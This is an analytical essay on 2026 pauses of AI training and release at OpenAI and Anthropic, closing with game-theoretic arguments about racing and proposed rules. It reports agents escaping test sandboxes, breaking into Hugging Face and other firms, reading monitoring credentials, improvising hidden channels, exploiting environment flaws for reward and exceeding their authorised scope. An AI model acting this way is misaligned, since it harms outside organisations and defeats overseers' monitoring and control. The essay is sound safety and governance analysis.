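OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but only after it had reached every user. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held models back at least ten times at an earlier stage, during training, internal use or limited release. Half of these holds followed incidents in which models did things nobody had authorised. The rest followed worrying test results, except for one that had no particular trigger. The holds after incidents tended to be broader and shorter than the others, which usually covered one model.

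The developer itself made the decision every time, and its announcements rarely named the people responsible.

| When (2026) | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | Use by selected partners | The model's dangerous capabilities | Unclear |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Use of other models | Failures during internal use | New tests and monitoring |
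| Two weeks after the July incident | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Break-in at Hugging Face | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Smaller runs | The break-in and Astra's test results | Tested safeguards, more evidence of alignment |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra, and work on it below new security standards | Astra work that met the standards | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Safeguards sufficient for that level |
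| Several weeks in summer | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training, customer products | Break-ins at three organisations | New safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal tool use of its most capable models | Customer products | A research model reached the internet | Confidence in added safeguards |
| From 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Use of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Unclear |
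| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some new models | Sales of models already released | Misuse detection below standard | Better misuse detection |
| November to January at least | Anthropic: initial training of its next model | Other research, customer products | No incident, according to Anthropic | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

### The warnings before Hugging Face

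In one case, OpenAI withdrew access to a model trained to work on a single task for a long time, after limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had not caught (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, changed the training and added monitoring that follows a whole task. This is roughly how staged release should work, because a small group encountered the failures first, while OpenAI could still withdraw access.

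OpenAI published that account on 20 July. According to its later incident report, it discovered the same day that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately lowered. Between 11 and 13 July they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test.

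Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also reports that they got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

OpenAI had two warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents going online without permission and passing messages through a channel they had improvised. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same channel, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The attack began two weeks later. OpenAI has since said that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

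The decision to go ahead on 27 June was probably a mistake, even given what was known at the time. Suppose a break-in would do 1,000 times as much harm as stopping for a day, and a day's investigation would catch half of the real problems. Stopping was then worthwhile if the chance of a real problem was above 1 in 500. Agents had already gone online without permission a month before, and it is hard to see how anyone who knew this could have put the chance lower.

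The team that saw the agents in May may not have told the staff on call, who would then have lacked the clear bad news that escalation of commitment requires. Before Challenger, senior shuttle managers lacked such news too. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the on-call staff were attached to the evaluation either. The May incident was also a near miss, and people tend to find near misses reassuring when nobody has been hurt.

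OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most serious alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, which would be the stronger protection because the staff on call in June could also have stopped the evaluation and chose not to.

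### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

The break-in moved OpenAI's leaders in a way the earlier warnings had not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

OpenAI stopped internal uses of its frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

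OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does.

The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI included alignment results for Astra in the announcement but didn't say which of them, if any, it had relied on in deciding to restart.

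That gap matters because OpenAI's investigation found that training may have encouraged the behaviour behind the break-in. When their proper tools weren't working, agents sometimes earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Stronger isolation makes such behaviour less dangerous, but the next model may still learn it unless OpenAI also fixes the rewards.

### Astra reaches the "Critical" level

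OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the clearest case of a developer delaying a model because of a written rule. Tests over the previous few days had shown that Astra was much better at hacking than earlier models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. It therefore paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and delayed the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

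OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model was dangerous. Boaz Barak, one of its safety researchers, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) asked whether the caution had come too late, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. The timing also makes it impossible to know whether OpenAI would have applied the rule as strictly in June, before the Hugging Face incident.

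Constantin suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do. But Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos from general release for months, so that is true only if withholding a finished model doesn't count as slowing down.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It gave three main results:

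- On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests.
- When an automatic reviewer blocked an action, Astra never tried to get round the block.

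The first result means that about one forbidden request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI added other filters. The two clean records are encouraging, but if OpenAI ran 100 tests of each kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

An outside test was much less reassuring. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI had built that test around a known incident, and a model could learn to avoid that particular mistake and still exceed its task in other ways.

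It is unclear whether OpenAI had the institute's result when it began to release Astra on 3 September, but the company had reason to limit the release even without that result. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions. That is a restricted release in the sense used for the pump, and it is fairly easy to defend because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

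The restriction also burdened users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so giving a dangerous tool to selected defenders first may be both the careful choice and a good way to win customers.

### Eleven days in September

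The next pause began 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it stopped training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models.

Accounts differ on what triggered the pause. The Insider links it to reports that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks, and the Associated Press also connected it with those incidents. OpenAI's account points to the configuration error. That explanation fits the start date better, though bad publicity may have made a broad pause more attractive.

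To decide whether it was safe to resume training, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

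This was better evidence than a document review would have been, because the tests could fail and did. But in the statement that The Tribune carried, OpenAI said only that it had found no trivially easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There might still be a difficult way to get online unnoticed, or an easy way that the monitors would notice.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the monitors. Earlier in the year, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings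 on 22 October.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the September pause. It halted the rollout on 28 September because of concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the public release had been due in October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

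In this case, a warning from staff reached people who could act on it, and they did so before release. In April 2025, OpenAI had overruled testers who thought the GPT-4o update was slightly off. The concern about GPT-6.1 Astra was harder to dismiss because it was more specific and was backed by test results. Waiting also did little harm to users, since they already had GPT-6 Astra. Given what the company reportedly knew, going ahead would have been hard to justify.

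### Anthropic, from Mythos to the November delay

Anthropic's longest hold began before any of these incidents. Tech Trenches, a software blog, reports that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June and in April called it too dangerous for the public. In October Dario Amodei said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this. The same blog reports that, despite the limits on access, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

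On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a company that reviewed only 10,000 runs would have had about an 80% chance of finding none. Some of the break-ins were months old, so nobody had noticed them when they happened.

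Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards because they were being tested, and that in one case a third party's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 1 September it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, including a system that, according to Fortune, blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

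Anthropic's public statements in August gave readers no reason to suspect that it had paused anything. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 1 September, so it must have begun before 19 August. Perhaps Anthropic meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's.

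On 30 November Anthropic announced two further holds, which some reports treated as one. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, though CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

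Anthropic paused the general release of some new frontier models. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. He said Anthropic had also limited staff use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic was applying a readiness criterion, but outsiders can't tell what score a classifier must reach.

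Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is unusual because the company said no incident or specific concern had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, gives its main aims as protecting the model's weights from theft and improving alignment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is moving technical staff to safety work and building more secure computing systems during the delay.

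Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim has some support from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would now bring as much progress as about twelve weeks did then. But the delay may reduce progress by less than that, because researchers can keep working on other things before January, and what they learn may improve the postponed training run.

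In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) doesn't present any of this as the start of a general halt. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely.

### Late models at Google, Meta and xAI

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is late because it behaves badly or because it scores badly. The company usually has reason to prefer the first explanation, because it makes the company sound responsible rather than slow.

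ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. This is plausible, because KTVU lists an incident on 5 August in which a Muse model hacked another company during a badly configured test. But Zuckerberg was also arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and a delay at his own company supported that argument. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of the delay was for safety without the test results or the original launch date.

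The evidence that Google held back for safety is weaker still. United Daily News reported that Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but there is little public sign that safety was the reason. Google did disclose in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, and KTVU says the disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. xAI doesn't appear to have announced a safety pause in 2026. For these three companies, it is more accurate to leave open whether product delays reflected caution.

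### Stopping with and without an incident

The holds that followed incidents were mostly short: two weeks in one case and eleven days in another at OpenAI, and several weeks at Anthropic. Among the holds that began without an incident, Mythos was held for about four months, Astra for nearly four weeks, and Anthropic's pretraining for at least six weeks. There are only ten cases, and the companies chose which to disclose, so the pattern may not last.

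A pause after an incident often covers many projects because the same weakness could affect all of them, so each further day is expensive. Withholding one model costs a company much less when it has others to sell, so a long hold isn't necessarily a greater sacrifice than a short one.

The evidence that ended each kind of hold also differed. After incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly looked for evidence that they had repaired the test environment and could detect another escape. For Astra, OpenAI also needed evidence about strangers who might misuse the model. That evidence is harder to get because attackers adapt to safeguards, while a configuration error stays fixed once repaired. This difficulty helps explain why, at the end of November, Anthropic was still holding back general releases until it had better classifiers.

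Pausing before an incident protects people better than pausing after one, if the developer uses the time well, but it is harder for managers to defend to colleagues because nobody can point to a victim. The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI's leaders an obvious reason to stop. The May warning concerned much the same behaviour but led to no comparable pause.

### Escalation, learning or neither?

OpenAI paused, restarted, paused again after a new incident, and restarted again, all within about ten weeks. This could be escalation of commitment if the company restarted because it had invested too much to wait.

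The restart on 28 August is the best candidate for a case of escalation of commitment. OpenAI was committed to its largest training run, had recently received bad news and could have waited. In September its agents found ways out of the restricted environments in at most eleven days, so another round of testing in August might have found some of the same weaknesses. If so, restarting was a mistake that OpenAI could have avoided with a modest delay.

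But OpenAI had already tested its environments in August, and it isn't clear whether the model that reached the internet on 20 September came from the restarted run. The access was limited and OpenAI contained it. The protections may therefore have been enough to make the restart reasonable, even though something went wrong afterwards. The fourth part of the test for escalation, that continuing was the worse choice given what was known at the time, remains unproven.

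OpenAI's response to the second incident also doesn't look like escalation or the normalisation of deviance. About two months passed between the first warning in May and the pause after the Hugging Face incident. The September pause apparently began on the day of the incident. It also covered more work, although the harm was much smaller. If people had grown used to escapes, they would probably have reacted less the second time.

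OpenAI seems to have learned to stop sooner. It is less clear whether the company has learned to restart at the right time, because its agents kept finding weaknesses after each round of repairs. More capable models may be better at finding them, so a standard that was sufficient in August could be too low in September even if no one relaxed it.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of whether things are improving, because a company that looks harder will find more, including problems that began long before. Since July, OpenAI has searched its records more thoroughly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A better measure would be how often agents escape in tests of similar difficulty before and after each restart.

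### Can anyone check a pause?

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case for scepticism about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

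According to the blog, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its public prospectus of 26 October. The company wrote that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, and it listed the delay among the risks to its business. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as a demonstration of the company's principles.

The prospectus weakens the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay. False statements to investors carry legal risk, and the blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The prospectus also appeared before the planned November start, so Anthropic didn't invent the delay afterwards to explain a late model. The prospectus can't show whether the original date was realistic, or whether Anthropic would have needed the extra weeks for technical reasons anyway.

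Continued product releases are weaker evidence against the delay than they seem. Anthropic never said it would stop releasing everything, and a model that has passed its tests may be safe to sell while a more capable one isn't safe to train. Still, the releases show that a headline about a "pause" can exaggerate what stopped. OpenAI's products also continued throughout its pauses.

Training pauses are generally harder to check than withheld releases. Customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra isn't available, and the small group with access to Astra's advanced functions can compare them with the public version. Nobody outside OpenAI could see that the company had stopped its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI gave its full account on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and announced the October restart about three weeks after it happened.

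The companies reply mainly by pointing to what they have given up. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and OpenAI mentions the cost of its security work and delays to research. These sacrifices are probably real, but each company calculated its own, and a lost lead is especially hard to measure because it depends on what rivals would have done.

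OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism of how it discloses misaligned behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes the company as saying that these practices "need to expand". OpenAI said there was no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a security breach, and that it was working on a framework for such reports.

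Greater openness can make a company look worse than its rivals. Torr, an expert, told Scientific American that some companies may not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI about such an incident. OpenAI has six of the ten rows in the table of holds partly because it has published so much about its failures. A developer that never looked for escapes, or found them and did not disclose them, would have no pauses to list.

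Outside reviewers can narrow the gap only if they see the right records. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic before its November report, but Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. That review covered the speed of AI development, not the dates of a pause. To check the January start, a reviewer would need the November plan, the list of safety work Anthropic intended to finish first, and the logs from the computers that will do the training.

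## Do rivals make a pause pointless?

A developer that pauses can't make its rivals pause too. Many people in AI therefore argue like this:

1. If we pause, a less careful rival takes the lead.
2. The world is then no safer than if we had carried on.
3. So we should not pause.

Someone who argues that rivals make a pause pointless isn't necessarily escalating, because the argument is about future consequences, not past investment. But it is convenient for a developer that already wants to go ahead. Every developer can also use it at the same time, since each can believe that the others are less careful.

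### Would a rival take the lead, and would that cancel the benefit?

Whether a rival takes the lead depends on how far behind it is and how long the pause lasts. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei says that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. On those figures, a developer that paused for six weeks could lose its lead over an American rival, but probably not over a Chinese one. If it paused for a year, it could lose its lead over both.

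A developer can also lose its lead without pausing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies can't yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights. A thief able to use the weights would catch up almost at once. A pause to improve security, which was one purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay, could therefore protect more of a developer's lead than it gives up.

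Rivals may also slow down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other companies, but that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI paused later that month. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

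The claim that the rival is less careful needs evidence too. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks almost equal scores, so neither company has much reason to call the other reckless.

Even if a less careful rival does take the lead, the world may still be safer. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. If one developer pauses for the year, the chance falls to 5%. If the other then gets careless and its own risk rises to 8%, the world is still safer than before. The pause backfires only if the rival's risk nearly doubles. (The developer also has to use the time to fix something, or it will only have postponed its own 5%.)

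The argument that rivals make a pause pointless is much more convincing for deliberate misuse than for accidents. An attacker needs only one capable model and will choose the least protected one. But when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, stopping them would have prevented the break-in regardless of what Google was doing.

The stakes are highest if the winner could permanently dominate everyone else, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage. They doubt that a small lead would be enough. If domination requires a large lead, a pause of a few weeks is unlikely to decide who dominates.

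### Two games

The argument also assumes that only one side pauses. Game theory can show when it would make sense for both to pause. In the table, higher numbers are better for you, and your rival faces the same choice.

| | Your rival pauses | Your rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3 | 0 |
| You go ahead, first game | 4 | 1 |
| You go ahead, second game | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that your rival pauses. In both games, pausing is worth 3q on average. In the first game, going ahead is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. That is always 1 more than pausing, so both developers go ahead and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same numbers in one version of their analysis.

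In the second game, going ahead alone yields only 2, perhaps because the leader risks an accident and gains little from being first. Going ahead is then worth q + 1 on average. The two choices are equal at q = 50%, and pausing is better above that. Even if both developers want to pause, they may go ahead because neither trusts the other to pause.

Verification, a way to check whether the rival has really paused, can solve the second game by itself. If each developer can see that the other has stopped, q is close to 1 and neither gains by restarting. In the first game, the same knowledge makes cheating more tempting, because going ahead against a rival that has certainly paused has a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for pausing too. Verification helps there only if a developer caught cheating faces a penalty. The penalty must be greater than 1 if inspectors catch every breach, and greater than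 2 if they catch half.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the prize for racing alone is smaller than supporters of racing believe. At one point they lower it from 4 to 3 and say racing is then no longer the dominant choice. But with a prize of 3, pausing still does worse unless the rival is certain to pause, so this change wouldn't persuade a nervous developer. They ask readers not to rely on the exact numbers. Their better argument is that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so q depends partly on what you do.

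Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask which game two rival states would be playing if they tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, because they fear catastrophe more than defeat.
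- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the second game.
- The leader pauses and the state behind it races.

Pausing is the leader's best choice even in the last situation, the one opponents of a pause warn about. The leader expects to win anyway, and racing would add to the danger.

The more a state values winning, the worse catastrophe must be to justify a pause. Suppose a state would certainly lose by pausing, losing is worth nothing to it, and it would win by racing unless catastrophe struck. If racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the state should race unless catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a mutual pause currently look limited, though they think fear of catastrophe is growing. Their preprint has not been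 peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

In the two games, a developer either stops or continues, but in practice it could also continue with fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

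Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

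Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e·n)

If that value is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity reduce safety. A larger μ increases safety because cutting corners then does less to make up for a lack of skill.

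Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, is more cautious because it has to choose for the average case. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than to know only its own.

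When teams in a race know only their own capability, the weakest take the most risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human participants in such a race, and its title suggests a similar result.

The result concerns how capable each team is, so it does not mean that developers should hide whether they have paused. An inspector could confirm that a company's training run is idle without telling its rivals how good its latest AI is. Teams in the model also can't pause, make agreements or withdraw an AI once they have built it, though these options matter in practice.

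### The most optimistic of five

Rivals can cause trouble even if they aren't racing and all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each follows her own judgement, the action will happen more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

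Suppose five developers have similar models that are too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model.

If one of the five decides never to release, the chance falls only to 34%. The rival argument is right that one careful developer can't solve the problem, but that developer's care isn't pointless, because it still lowers the chance.

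The curse also gives a developer a reason to doubt its own judgement. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the curse to the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder may well have overestimated the item's value. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone assesses it, and each of five developers judges both safe and dangerous models correctly 90% of the time. If one developer judges the model safe and the other four judge it dangerous, the chance that it is safe is only about 1 in 700.

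If the developers instead agreed to release a model only when at least three of the five thought it safe, the chance of releasing a dangerous one would fall from 41% to below 1%. Letting any one of them veto a release would reduce that chance further, but if each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would hold back a safe model 41% of the time.

These figures assume independent mistakes. If all five developers relied on the same flawed test, they would be wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote wouldn't help. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group.

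### Rivals in the companies' own rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework says what the company may do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must also:

- judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
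- say publicly that it is making the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show this.

OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have raised the risk, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, blocking the same request in ChatGPT achieves little.

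It makes less sense for a model that does damage by itself, because a second such model adds a second source of harm. The clause doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Its promise to keep OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's is also weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and keep that promise. The limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards then depends almost entirely on its own judgement that the overall risk hasn't risen. The clause may not last. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document.

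Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios reports that the company withdrew its pledge to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reason was essentially the rival argument, that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections.

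An unconditional promise to pause is weak in the first game, where a developer that always pauses gets 0 whenever its rival goes ahead. But if leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a promise that applies only with a significant lead may never apply. That kind of promise also gives rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to pause, which matters in the second game. A promise to pause if the others do would have avoided both problems, though it would need verification.

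Amodei still promises to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice this in time and then act on it. Anthropic has still paused several times since it dropped its old pledge, but it chose to do so each time, and the pledge was meant to apply even when the company might not want to pause.

### Two proposals on 30 November

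On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules that would also apply to their rivals. Amodei wants legislation that, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in research to improve its successors, so that people have time to study the model first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei argues that voluntary promises aren't enough because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public, much as in the example of the five developers.

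A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a series of capability thresholds that no developer should pass without showing that its safeguards are sufficient. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, and complains that it now makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable rules.

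OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Greek news site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced. Altman called it "a high-level idea", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Publishing OpenAI's progress also shows rivals how close they are, which in the race model can increase the risk. Publication may still be worthwhile if it leads to enforceable thresholds, but not if it leads only to a ranking of laboratories.

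The most common objection to both plans is that China won't follow them. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A waiting period is a much smaller step than a moratorium. Even if developers lost every day of it, one wait would use up between a sixth and a half of a lead of six to 12 months. The real loss should be smaller, because developers could keep using their older models for research during the wait. But the waits would recur with each new model, and over several years they could add up to more than the lead.

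Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow such precautions, and agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone took part. The answer would show whether Amodei's objection is about trust and verification or is mainly for reasons other than China.

Another objection is that regulation protects incumbents. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that only the largest laboratories can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules. Congress can partly avoid this by exempting smaller firms. According to amuseonx's newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment by licensed outsiders only for developers with revenue above $5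 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The remaining concern in the newsletter is that there will be too few assessors, so companies will wait months for approval.

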